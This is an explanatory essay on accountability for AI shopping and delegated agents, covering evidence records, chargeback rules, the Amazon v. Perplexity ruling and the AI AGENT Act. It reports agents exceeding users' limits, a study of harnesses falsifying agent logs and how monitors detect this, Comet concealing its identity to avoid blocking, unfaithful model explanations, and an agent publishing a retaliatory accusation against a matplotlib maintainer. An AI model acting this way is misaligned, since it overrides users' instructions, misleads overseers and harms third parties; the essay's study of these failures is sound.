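Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, describes a simpler dispute in Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026). A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway.

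When the user disputes the charge, the retailer shows that the order came through her account, the agent provider shows that she told the agent not to buy, and the payment service shows the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none of them links the charge to the task she gave the agent.

An investigator could match the records by time and amount, but the retailer might still argue that the user changed her mind and told the agent to go ahead. The access token doesn't show whether she did, because she may have approved it weeks before this task.

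### Five conditions for a chain of evidence

Luitel argues that five things have to be in place before such records can settle a dispute:

| Condition | Record that could meet it | Who holds it | Who could falsify or withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's account, the agent and the task are tied together | An authorisation record with the provider's signature | The provider, with copies at the retailer and payment service | The provider, before signing |
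| The limits belong to this task | The user's own words and the rule she approved | The provider, and the user if she gets a copy | The provider |
| Entries at different companies can be linked | A task reference in every log | Each company | Any company that leaves it out |
| A check comes before each action | An entry with the rule, the decision and the time | The retailer | The retailer |
| Later changes are detectable | A tamper-evident log | Each company | The log's writer, by recording something false at the start |

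The provider's signature stops other companies from altering the authorisation record, but the provider could sign a record that was already wrong.

Luitel also wants the provider to keep the user's original words with the structured rule. For the shirt, the rule might allow the agent to search for 15 minutes but forbid it to buy anything or give another agent the authority to buy. An investigator could compare the two records to see whether the provider's software translated the request correctly. The user should keep a copy of both, since they could be evidence against the provider.

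The task reference is a random code that links log entries to one job and grants no authority. If the agent attached the code from an earlier task that did allow buying, the link would be false, so the retailer has to check the code against the signed record.

Only the check at checkout would have stopped the shirt order. The retailer would find "no purchase" in the signed record and refuse the order, even though the token permitted buying. However, the retailer profits from the sale and also writes the log of the check, so it would be safer for the payment service to repeat the check.

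AP2's mandates and receipts provide some of these records. But Luitel says the protocol doesn't specify how long companies must keep them or how to retrieve them. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a study of how ready merchants' websites are for agents, adds that mandates exist only where a merchant has adopted them.

Official work is at an early stage. The US standards institute NIST published a draft concept paper on agent identity in February 2026, but its initial effort covers agents inside organisations and excludes those from untrusted outside sources. A consumer's shopping agent would usually fall into the excluded group.

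### Why an intact log can be false

A company can make later changes to its log detectable by giving each entry a hash that depends on the one before:

hₙ = SHA-256(hₙ₋₁ ‖ entryₙ)

The symbol ‖ means "joined to". If someone edits entry 5, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. The log's writer could still recalculate the whole chain, so an outsider needs to hold a recent hash for comparison.

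Even then, the chain proves only that nobody changed the entries afterwards. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a coding agent by altering its harness, the software that runs the agent and writes its log, to record false information. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28.

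Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote them. Three had only an append-only log that the software wrote itself, and the other thirteen had no such log.

Gaps also occur without tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and saved no record of it or the rejection. Its logs omitted tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Across all five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

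The proposed remedy is a second record that the harness can't alter. It covers the traffic between the harness and the model, the programs that run and the files that change. Software then checks each record against the other to find missing and invented entries. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. In an earlier test it found 109 of 115, but under the exemptions named in advance it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records.

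The results are strong evidence for keeping a second record, but they come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes. The method also depends on the honesty of whoever operates the second record, which in Ana's case would probably be the agent provider. The researchers addressed this by retrieving the model company's own copies of 708 calls, all of which matched. That check would help Ana only if the model came from a company other than the agent provider.

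*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains what a second record can settle. Before anyone reads the logs, the parties should agree on the policy, the period, the records needed, who writes each record and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict is then "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

In their invented example, a firm says that a person approves every e-mail its agent sends outside the firm. For one e-mail, the agent's chat window recorded a click by the user, but the authorization server had no approval covering that message. The firm's policy required such an approval, so this one e-mail contradicts the firm's claim. For another e-mail, the server's log was lost. The verdict on that e-mail is "undecidable", because the approval may have existed.

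Proving that an agent always obeys is harder than proving that it once disobeyed. Two months could have identical provider logs even if the agent made an unlogged booking over the limit in one of them. Someone who reads only those logs can't tell the two months apart, so they can't safely conclude that the agent always obeyed. A provider that claims its agent never exceeds a limit therefore needs evidence from outside its own logs that covers every booking, while Ana needs to prove only one bad booking.

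### Receipts from the service

The travel site is well placed to write the second record because it receives the agent's requests. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service issues a receipt for each request:

1. Ana's token contains a public encryption key that belongs to her.
2. The travel site handles the agent's request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of what the agent sent and received.
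3. The site encrypts the receipt with Ana's public key, signs it and publishes it in a public append-only log.
4. Ana searches the log using a hash of her token, checks the site's signature and decrypts the receipt.

The agent provider can't forge a receipt without the site's signing key, or read one without Ana's private key. In tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28. Each signed receipt was 467 bytes. Figuera used a simulated log, so these times don't include network delays.

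The receipt wouldn't show the $340 price in readable form. Ana would need the original booking message, which she could match to the hash. The receipt also wouldn't contain her instruction, so it could prove what the agent did but not what she wanted.

A missing receipt proves little. The agent may have made no request, the site may have issued no receipt, or the log's operator may have returned only some of the receipts. A dishonest site could also sign a false receipt. Figuera reports that no services had adopted Sello in 2026, and says that they have no built-in reason to do so. A merchant that often loses disputes over agents' orders might have a reason to adopt it.

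### From complaint to decision

For Ana's debit card payment, Regulation E sets the timetable for a claim against her bank:

1. Ana reports the payment within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that shows it. She gives the date, the amount and her reasons as far as she can. A phone call is enough, although the bank may ask for written confirmation within ten business days.
2. The bank has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for debit card purchases, if it provisionally returns the money within those ten business days.
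3. The bank decides. It must correct an error within one business day of finding it, and it must report the result within three business days of finishing. If it rejects the claim, it must explain why, and Ana can ask for the documents it relied on.
4. If the card network's rules allow, the bank can try to recover the money from the merchant through a chargeback. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence through its own bank. If the two banks still disagree, one of them can ask the card network to rule.

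For a credit card, Ana must send a written notice within the same 60 days. The card issuer must acknowledge it within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. The card networks set separate deadlines for chargebacks, commonly 120 days to open one and 30 to 45 days for the merchant's side to respond.

Ana would file her complaint, her instruction to the agent and any confirmation she received. The travel site would file the order, the price, the cancellation terms and evidence that the order came through her account. The agent provider isn't a party to the chargeback, so the bank may not see the provider's log unless Ana obtains it.

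Shopify announced on 25 November that it now gives merchants more evidence to contest chargebacks on agents' orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026). Since April, merchants have also been able to send banks Compelling Evidence 3.0 through Visa's Order Insight service. This evidence links a disputed order to earlier, undisputed ones, for example by showing that they came from the same account and device. It can show that no stranger placed the order, but the shirt order would pass this test despite the instruction not to buy.

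Who bears the burden of proof depends on whom Ana is in dispute with. If she disputes a debit payment, the bank bears the burden, but it need only show that she gave the agent access. If the hotel sues her for the price, the hotel has to prove a contract that binds her.

If Ana claims against the agent provider, she has to prove her instruction, the provider's breach of duty and her loss, normally by showing that each is more likely than not. Her limit matters most in this claim, which is also the one where she bears the burden of proof and the provider holds the evidence.

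### Dispute categories and agents' mistakes

Visa sorts disputes into fraud, authorisation, processing errors and consumer disputes, each with numbered conditions that Visa's *Merchants Dispute Management Guidelines* lists. "Authorisation" is misleading here, because it means the bank's approval of a card payment and not the cardholder's consent. Some complaints about an agent's purchase fit these categories well:

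| Complaint | Closest category | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A thief used a stolen payment token | Fraud | Good |
| The site agreed to $340 but charged $360 | Processing error | Good |
| The hotel had no room for Ana | Consumer dispute 13.1, services not received | Good |
| Ana cancelled within the site's terms but got no refund | Consumer dispute 13.7, cancelled services | Good |
| The agent ignored her $300 limit | Fraud | Poor |
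| The agent ordered a shirt after "do not buy" | Fraud | Poor |
| The agent misread the calendar and booked the wrong night | None | None |

The complaints that fit are about something a thief, a merchant or a hotel did. In the last three complaints, the merchant supplied what the agent ordered, and no outsider used the account. The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, gives similar examples, including an agent that renews a subscription or reorders something its user no longer needs.

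TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* points out that the only question in the chargeback process is whether the cardholder authorised the transaction. When an agent makes a mistake, it also matters what the user asked for and how the agent interpreted the request. A new dispute category could cover both, but someone would still have to pay, and an honest merchant could reasonably object to bearing the cost. If the purchase is a shirt, returning it is probably easier than disputing the charge.

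de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, propose a separate process for deciding such cases. It would treat six questions separately: whether the agent had permission, what it did, whether that met the user's request, who caused any failure, what loss followed and who should pay. The parties would agree beforehand on the terms of the task and the weakest evidence that could support a payment. Software and human reviewers would examine the evidence, and the decision would stay provisional until the time for an appeal had passed.

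This suits Ana's dispute better than a fraud claim because it separates the agent's permission to book from its failure to stay within $300. But the system comes from a company, Evolutionairy AI, and the travel site, the agent provider and the payment companies would all have to accept the system's decisions. A human review could easily cost more than the $40 in dispute, so small purchases would have to rely on automatic checks, such as comparing a price with a limit.

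### Records of the hotel booking

Each record of Ana's booking can establish some facts and leaves others open:

| Record | Who writes it | Fact it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's conversation with the agent | Agent provider | She set a $300 limit and didn't mention refunds | Whether the log is complete |
| Messages between the two agents | Provider of either agent | Whether the search agent received the limit | Why an agent left it out |
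| Token and consent record | Authorization server | The agent had permission to book | Any limit on the price |
| Signed checkout | Travel site | The site offered this room at $340 on these terms | Whether Ana saw the offer |
| Payment mandate, if there is one | Ana's device or agent provider | Someone with an accepted key signed a $300 limit | Whether Ana understood it |
| Payment record | Bank | The site received $340 at a certain time | Ana's limit and the refund terms |
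| Reservation record | Hotel | The hotel kept a room for her, and whether she stayed | Why the agent chose that room |

Together, these records might show where the extra $40 came from. If the message to the search agent doesn't mention $300, the booking agent left the limit out. If the message includes the limit but the search agent returned a price before tax, the search agent probably caused the error. If both agents worked with the full price and the site's last page showed a higher one, the site raised it. In all three cases, the booking agent confirmed a price above the limit, so its provider would struggle to put all the blame on the other companies.

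The refund terms need a separate record. The Legal Context Protocol is an open standard that records the terms an agent accepts before a purchase and pauses higher-risk choices until a person approves them (PYMNTS, *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept*, 2026). Such a record could prove that the agent accepted a non-refundable room, but it couldn't establish whether Ana would have agreed, because she never said.

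### Explanations and reruns

Ana could ask the agent why it paid $340, and it might reply that no suitable room cost less. But a language model's explanation is newly generated text, and it may not describe how the agent came to make the payment. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) warns that written reasoning can persuade readers without reflecting how the model reached its decision.

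Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that uses the hint admits it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models admitted it less than 20% of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes unreliable reasoning without hints, in which models answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. None of these tests involved purchases, so they don't show how often a shopping agent gives false reasons.

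An agent's explanation can still help an investigator decide where to look. If the agent says the search agent quoted $295, the investigator can check that against the messages between the agents. The messages are the evidence, and the explanation adds little once the investigator has read them.

The problem remains when another model reads the log. In the study by Dai and colleagues, three models identified the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, but they overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence rested on anything beyond the agent's own words. The model that best separated altered logs from clean ones detected 49% of the altered logs, while groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, detected 37%.

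The provider might instead repeat Ana's request to see what the agent does. Otsuka and colleagues point out that identical inputs can produce different outputs, partly because models generate text with some randomness. Suppose the agent breaks a price limit in 5% of runs. It would still have a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of keeping to the limit in 20 runs in a row, so 20 clean runs would be weak evidence that it kept to the limit in the original run. If it broke the limit in eight of the 20, Ana would have good evidence of a fault in the software. The rooms and prices would also have changed since the booking, so a fair rerun needs saved copies of the original pages.

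### Privacy and missing records

A full log might reveal much more than the booking, including Ana's calendar, the reason for her trip, her colleagues' names and her other requests to the agent. She shouldn't have to send all of this to the bank and the hotel to dispute $340.

One solution is to disclose only the entries that matter and give hashes of the rest. The hashes show that the hidden entries exist and let a judge check any entry that is disclosed later. Each entry needs a random value added before hashing, because otherwise a short entry is easy to guess. Someone who suspected that an entry contained only a price limit could hash every whole-dollar amount up to $10,000 and look for a match.

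A provider that chooses which entries to disclose can leave out the damaging ones. An arbitrator could examine the hidden entries privately and disclose only those that bear on the dispute. Sello's encrypted receipts hide most of the details, but Figuera acknowledges that the public log still shows which service signed each receipt and the receipt's token reference. Anyone with Ana's token could find all the receipts linked to it.

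The law gives Ana limited help in getting the provider's records. A court can order a company to produce documents, but her bank cannot order an agent provider to do so when it investigates under Regulation E. The EU AI Act requires automatic logging only for high-risk systems. As Zhao and colleagues note, that duty starts in December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another, and an ordinary shopping agent may fall into neither.

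Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record is missing. It seems reasonable to put it on the company that controlled the record and could easily have kept it. If Ana has a screenshot of her instruction setting a $300 limit, and the provider can't show that its software compared the price with that limit, an arbitrator could presume that no comparison took place. The provider could protect itself without keeping her calendar by storing four short items for each purchase: the instruction, the limit, the final price and the result of the check.

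## Using services that refuse the agent

Suppose the travel site's terms allow only people to use customer accounts. The site offers no connection for agents, so Ana's booking agent works in her browser while she is logged in. Ana has permitted this, but the site's terms forbid it. *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, which a federal appeals court considered in 2026, is the leading American dispute over whose permission counts.

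### How Comet reached Amazon

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. Comet runs on the user's own computer, but the Assistant depends on instructions from Perplexity's servers. The law firm analysis Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the process, which works like this for a purchase:

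1. The user asks the Assistant to find or buy something on Amazon.
2. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers analyse the screenshot and send back an instruction, such as which button to click.
5. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon.

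Perplexity's servers choose the steps but never connect to Amazon's servers. Amazon receives requests from the customer's computer, under the customer's login.

Browsers normally send a "user-agent string", a short text that names the software, with each request. Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, for example in this string, and limit them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law* (2026). The legal services company HaystackID reports that Amazon alleged Comet used Google Chrome's string instead. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity had declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

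Amazon raised the matter with Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025. It also tried to block Comet by technical means, sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October, and sued four days later.

### Facebook v. Power Ventures and the March injunction

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Under the CFAA, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out, Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

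- intentionally accessed a computer,
- without authorisation or beyond what it was authorised to do,
- and so obtained information
- from a protected computer,
- causing at least $5,000 in losses within a year.

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a service that caused messages to be sent on Facebook, using login details that users had shared voluntarily. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Facebook could revoke the company's access despite the users' consent. The company's continued access after receiving a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised.

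Under this rule, the service's refusal overrides the user's permission. Judge Maxine Chesney applied it to Comet on 9 March 2026 and granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which barred the Assistant from Amazon while the case continued. She considered the question close but found that Amazon was likely to win, because Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes her ruling as an extension of the Power Ventures principle to AI agents.

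The legal commentator Kieran McCarthy objected in *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* that the order ignored Comet's role as the user's delegate, which was new because earlier disputes were mostly about companies that collected data. The objection has some force, but Power Ventures also had its users' permission, so delegation alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### The ruling of 4 August

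The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. It therefore didn't need to decide whether access was authorised, or whether Amazon's refusal overrode the customer's consent.

The three judges first asked whether Perplexity's own computers communicated with Amazon's. They found that only the user's browser did, drawing on a technical explanation in a brief by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), Mozilla and others.

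The judges then asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant as a tool to gain access. Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were not passive, because they directed the Assistant inside password-protected parts of the site. They replied that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's computers. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access, which means a person. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it was the user who gained access, with the Assistant's help.

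The court also had to explain why two earlier cases came out differently:

| Case | What the software did | Whose computer contacted the site | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Power Ventures* (2016) | Caused messages to be sent on Facebook | The company's, as the court assumed | The company was liable |
| *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022) | Collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's browser | The user's | The collection was not access by the company |
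| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026) | Browsed and shopped in the user's browser | The user's | The company was probably not liable |

The Assistant did more than BrandTotal's browser extension, which only collected data. But in both cases the company's servers did not contact the site, which Ropes & Gray considers the decisive fact.

Another argument relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA uses the same definition of access in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity's conduct were unauthorised access, its customers might have committed a crime by helping.

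The lenity argument seems stronger than the one about tools. As a tool, the Assistant can't be the offender, but both the customer and Perplexity could be using it, because the customer sets the task and Perplexity's servers determine the clicks. The court's answer is more convincing as a cautious reading of a criminal law than as a full account of who controls an agent.

This weakness matters more for the California law, which also covers a person who causes access. The court held that the claim under that law would probably fail for the same reason, even though Perplexity's instructions cause the browser to request particular pages.

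Courts also weigh the harm to each side when deciding whether to grant an injunction. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price, but the court found this weak and abstract. Amazon's security concerns did not persuade the judges either. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), Judge Milan Smith wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

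### What the court left open

The judges wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes their statement that the ruling covers only access under the CFAA, on the evidence about this product and this website. The judges expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, such as tort law, which covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract.

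On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September.

Amazon's claims under the two computer-access laws continue in the district court, because the appeal concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win. New evidence about how the Assistant works could still change the result. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the appeals court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had lost $5,000. It also did not consider a separate fraud provision of the CFAA, which Amazon had not pressed on appeal.

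### The case for the user and the case for the service

Ana can already log in to the travel site, see its prices and book a room, so it seems odd that she needs the site's permission to have software do this for her. Perplexity similarly argued that the only relevant access to Amazon came from Comet's users.

Refusing agents also raises a competition concern, because a large shop that can exclude independent agents can steer customers towards its own assistant or keep them looking at advertisements. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon's ban was meant to stifle AI rivals, and had earlier complained about how much advertising Amazon shows its customers. Goodman (2026) argues in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* that truly independent agents could help people find better deals and avoid dark patterns (designs that manipulate users). However, Perplexity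 has its own commercial interests, and an agent is independent only if its provider isn't paid to favour particular sellers.

Amazon's first objection is about security. A screenshot of an account page can contain a customer's address and past orders, and Comet sends screenshots to another company. The customer agreed to use the Assistant, but may not have realised how much it would transmit. If an attacker misled the agent with a planted instruction, Amazon would have to deal with the resulting orders and complaints. Amazon can't apply extra checks to an agent that looks like an ordinary Chrome user, or explain afterwards who placed an order.

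Agents can also make far more requests than people. Suppose a person looks at 20 pages before booking a hotel and an agent looks at 400. For 10,000 bookings, the site would serve 4 million pages instead of 200,000, with no increase in sales. This concern is probably weaker for an assistant working through one browser than for an agent that opens hundreds of connections at once.

A business can normally set conditions for using its property. In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, the law professor Eric Goldman points out that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and that website operators need some power to exclude visitors so they can repel attacks. He also expects operators to claim more of that power than they need. If every site could attach legal penalties to its own rules about software, people would have to study the terms before doing ordinary things online.

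Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is easier to defend than its ban on using them in customers' accounts. Identification lets a site investigate fraud and limit traffic without preventing customers from choosing an agent. But Amazon could also use the label to block every outside agent, so Perplexity had a practical reason to withhold it. Providers are more likely to identify their agents honestly if sites don't use that information to block them.

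### Contract, blocking and identification

A footnote in the ruling preserves Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. The travel site could therefore forbid agents in its terms and, if the terms allow it, close Ana's account when she uses one. It could also sue her for breach of contract, though few businesses would sue a customer over a hotel booking. Both remedies are against the user, and the agent's provider may not be bound by the terms if it never accepted them.

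The site might still have a claim against the provider. Wilson Sonsini lists several that the court left open:

- Tortious interference, for example if the provider wrongfully induced users to break their contracts with the site.
- Trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's property, which websites have applied to their servers.
- The part of federal copyright law that forbids bypassing technical protections.

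A company can win on the CFAA and still lose on other grounds. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting publicly available data from LinkedIn was not access "without authorization". But as Ropes & Gray recounts, the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

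Technical measures work faster than lawsuits. The site can limit how many pages one account may open per minute, look for behaviour typical of software, or require a fresh login before payment. But an agent that works in the user's browser at a human pace is hard to detect, and stricter tests will also stop some people. A customer who uses a screen reader or fills in forms unusually quickly might have to prove repeatedly that she is human.

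A site can ask agents to identify themselves in the user-agent string, but the string proves nothing, because the software can send any text. Blocking requests labelled "Comet" won't stop a Comet agent that uses a different label. Signed requests, such as those in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, are better evidence, but they don't help a site detect an agent that sends no signature and presents itself as a person.

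The most constructive option is for the site to offer agents a token with narrow permissions. An agent provider would then have less reason to use the customer's session, if the official connection was good enough to do the job.

### When an agent acts more independently

The court noted that a more autonomous agent, or one that communicates more directly with a website, might be judged differently. The likely results for Ana's agent depend on where it runs and who decides what it does:

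| Arrangement | Computer that contacts the travel site | Who accesses the site under the ruling's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks an assistant in her own browser to book a room | Ana's | Probably Ana |
| An agent on her laptop watches prices for a month and books when they fall | Ana's | Probably Ana, but less certain because the agent chooses when to act |
| Ana asks for a room, and an agent uses a browser on the provider's servers | The provider's | Uncertain, with a greater risk for the provider |
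| The provider sends an agent to collect prices for all its customers | The provider's | Probably the provider |

Even in the last case, the provider might not break the CFAA if the prices were public, because of *hiQ*.

Goldman compares the ruling with *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), a case about software that ticket brokers used to buy scarce tickets. RMG supplied the software and, as he understands the facts, also passed its customers' requests through internet addresses associated with the company, which made the requests harder to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman concludes that a provider can become the legally responsible party if it helps its users too actively, but that nobody yet knows how much help is too much.

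The same model could give the same instructions in the first and third arrangements, and the harm to the site would be the same. Yet Wilson Sonsini advises providers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their agents use. That advice gives them a reason to work through the user's logged-in browser, despite the broad access and unclear logs that come with it.

The travel site might also bring a CFAA claim against Ana herself, if she is the one who accesses it. Such a claim seems weak while her account is open and the agent uses only what it lets her access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person doesn't exceed authorised access by obtaining permitted information for an improper purpose. The claim could be stronger if the site closed her account and she used the agent to get back in.

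### The AI AGENT Act

Courts can decide whether a site may treat an agent as an intruder, but they can't easily require the site to build a connection for it. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would require the largest platforms to build one. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the bill in the U.S. Senate on 21 July as S. 5051, and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

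The bill follows a discussion draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), released on 29 June. The introduced version has the same number of pages, cites the same statutes and, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), has the same main parts. Large changes are therefore unlikely, although individual clauses may differ.

The bill's central provision is a right of delegation, which would let users appoint a "custodial user agent" to shop, manage their accounts and handle their posts on a large platform "on the same terms as a user". The platform would have to maintain an interface for such agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. If it connected its own agent to its services, it would have to offer competitors a functionally equivalent connection. A user's agent would get no more access than the user has.

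The June draft defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Amazon would almost certainly qualify, but a small hotel would not, and the travel site would qualify only if it were very large. This limit seems sensible because customers can often avoid a small business that refuses agents, and building a secure interface would cost such a business more in proportion to its sales.

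### Duties of the agent and its provider

To get access, the provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Under the draft, a person who runs an agent only for herself also counts as a provider, so Ana would apparently have to register even a home-made agent before connecting it to a large platform.

The agent would owe its user duties similar to a fiduciary's, meaning those of someone such as a trustee who must put another person's interests first. Several clauses of the June draft would apply directly to Ana's booking:

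| Duty in the June draft | Effect on Ana's booking |
|---|---|
| Follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations | Paying $340 would breach her $300 limit |
| Don't benefit the agent to the user's detriment | The agent couldn't choose a worse room to earn a commission |
| Use personal data only to provide the service | The provider couldn't use her calendar for advertising |
| Keep real-time records and give them to the user on request | Ana could obtain the log of the booking |
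| Don't pass authority to another company's agent without express, specific and revocable permission | She would have to approve the handover to an outside search agent |

The provider could not remove these duties through its terms or by asking Ana to waive them. The right to records would be particularly useful, since the provider holds much of the evidence she would need in a dispute. The draft exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete, so she would need to be careful about clearing her history.

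The draft doesn't give Ana a right to sue for the extra $40. She could complain to the FTC, which could remove the provider from the register or fine it, counting each affected user as a separate violation. But the draft attributes an agent's violations to its provider only when there is a pattern of them. Providers would therefore have good reason to fix agents that repeatedly ignored spending limits, but one mistaken booking might have no consequences.

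### When a platform could still refuse

Under the June draft, a platform could still refuse an agent if the agent's provider had not registered, the agent repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity, or the user had withdrawn consent. The FTC would have to write rules that make it easy for users to withdraw consent and ensure that the platform is notified promptly.

A platform could also set security and privacy standards, which it would have to file with the FTC for publication. If it refused an agent for failing them, the process would be:

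1. The platform reports the refusal to the FTC and gives the provider its reasons.
2. The provider has time to meet the standards, provisionally 14 days in the draft. The platform can keep the agent out until it does.
3. The provider can appeal to the FTC, which may grant access if the refusal was arbitrary or the information that the platform submitted did not support it.

A platform could deal with heavy traffic by limiting requests or charging for those above a threshold. The charge would have to be reasonably proportional to the cost, complexity and risk of providing access, and a provider could ask the FTC to review it. Charging addresses the complaint about server load better than a complete ban does, because an agent that opens 400 pages to book one room would have to pay for them or search more efficiently.

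The draft also forbids changes to an interface or its terms that unreasonably undermine agents' access. That rule would be hard to apply because a single change can have both good and bad effects. For example, a new login check might protect customers from fraud but also stop every outside agent for a week, and the FTC would have to judge whether the security benefit justified the interruption.

Some platforms might have to document their interfaces before they know which technical standards to follow. Large platforms would have 120 days after enactment to give competing providers this documentation, but the standards institute NIST would have 180 days to identify or develop the standards, including those for proving and revoking delegation.

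### What the bill leaves unresolved

The bill would not directly settle Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. It provides a separate means of access, through which the platform can recognise the agent and apply rules to it. Perplexity could register Comet and use that access, or continue working through the browser and risk claims under contract or tort law.

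The bill also doesn't determine when an agent can bind its user to a contract or who pays for the agent's mistakes. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a much more expensive booking than the user expected. The agent may have breached its duty to follow reasonable expectations, but the legislation doesn't establish whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider bears the cost.

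The June draft leaves businesses' losses to later proposals. Within 180 days, the FTC would have to form a working group with financial regulators and other federal agencies. The group would develop ways to prevent agents from harming businesses and the government when their actions result from "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The draft sets no deadline for the group's proposals, and the group's task doesn't cover harm to private individuals.

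## Harm to people who authorised nothing

Suppose Ana tells her agent to get her $340 back, and it posts a review on the travel site that falsely accuses the hotel's manager, Ben, of stealing from guests. The site accepts the review because Ana's token allows the agent to post reviews. Ana can cancel the token and the site can refuse it, but Ben never granted the agent any access, so he has none to revoke. Even if Ana disconnects the agent, the review stays online.

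Limits on tokens also fail when many agents approach the same person. For example, 200 agents could each keep to a limit of one proposed code change a day and together send a volunteer programmer 200 changes. If each change takes 15 minutes to review, the volunteer faces 50 hours of work every day.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called "crabby-rathbun" proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the task was open only to human contributors, and the matplotlib team was already dealing with a large volume of AI-generated code.

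The account belonged to an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, which people can host themselves. Willison (2026) says it responded to the rejection by linking to a blog post about Shambaugh's supposed prejudice. The post, dated 11 February, accused him of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because an AI agent wrote it.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to Shambaugh's account, copied on Longterm Wiki, the operator called the agent a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh's reputation. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no one company could see everything the agent did. The agent kept running for six days after the attack, and the operator did not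 explain why.

Ars Technica then published an article about the incident that attributed to Shambaugh quotations he had never said, and later admitted that AI had fabricated them. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses that the writers asked a chatbot for quotations and that it invented them because his site blocks AI agents.

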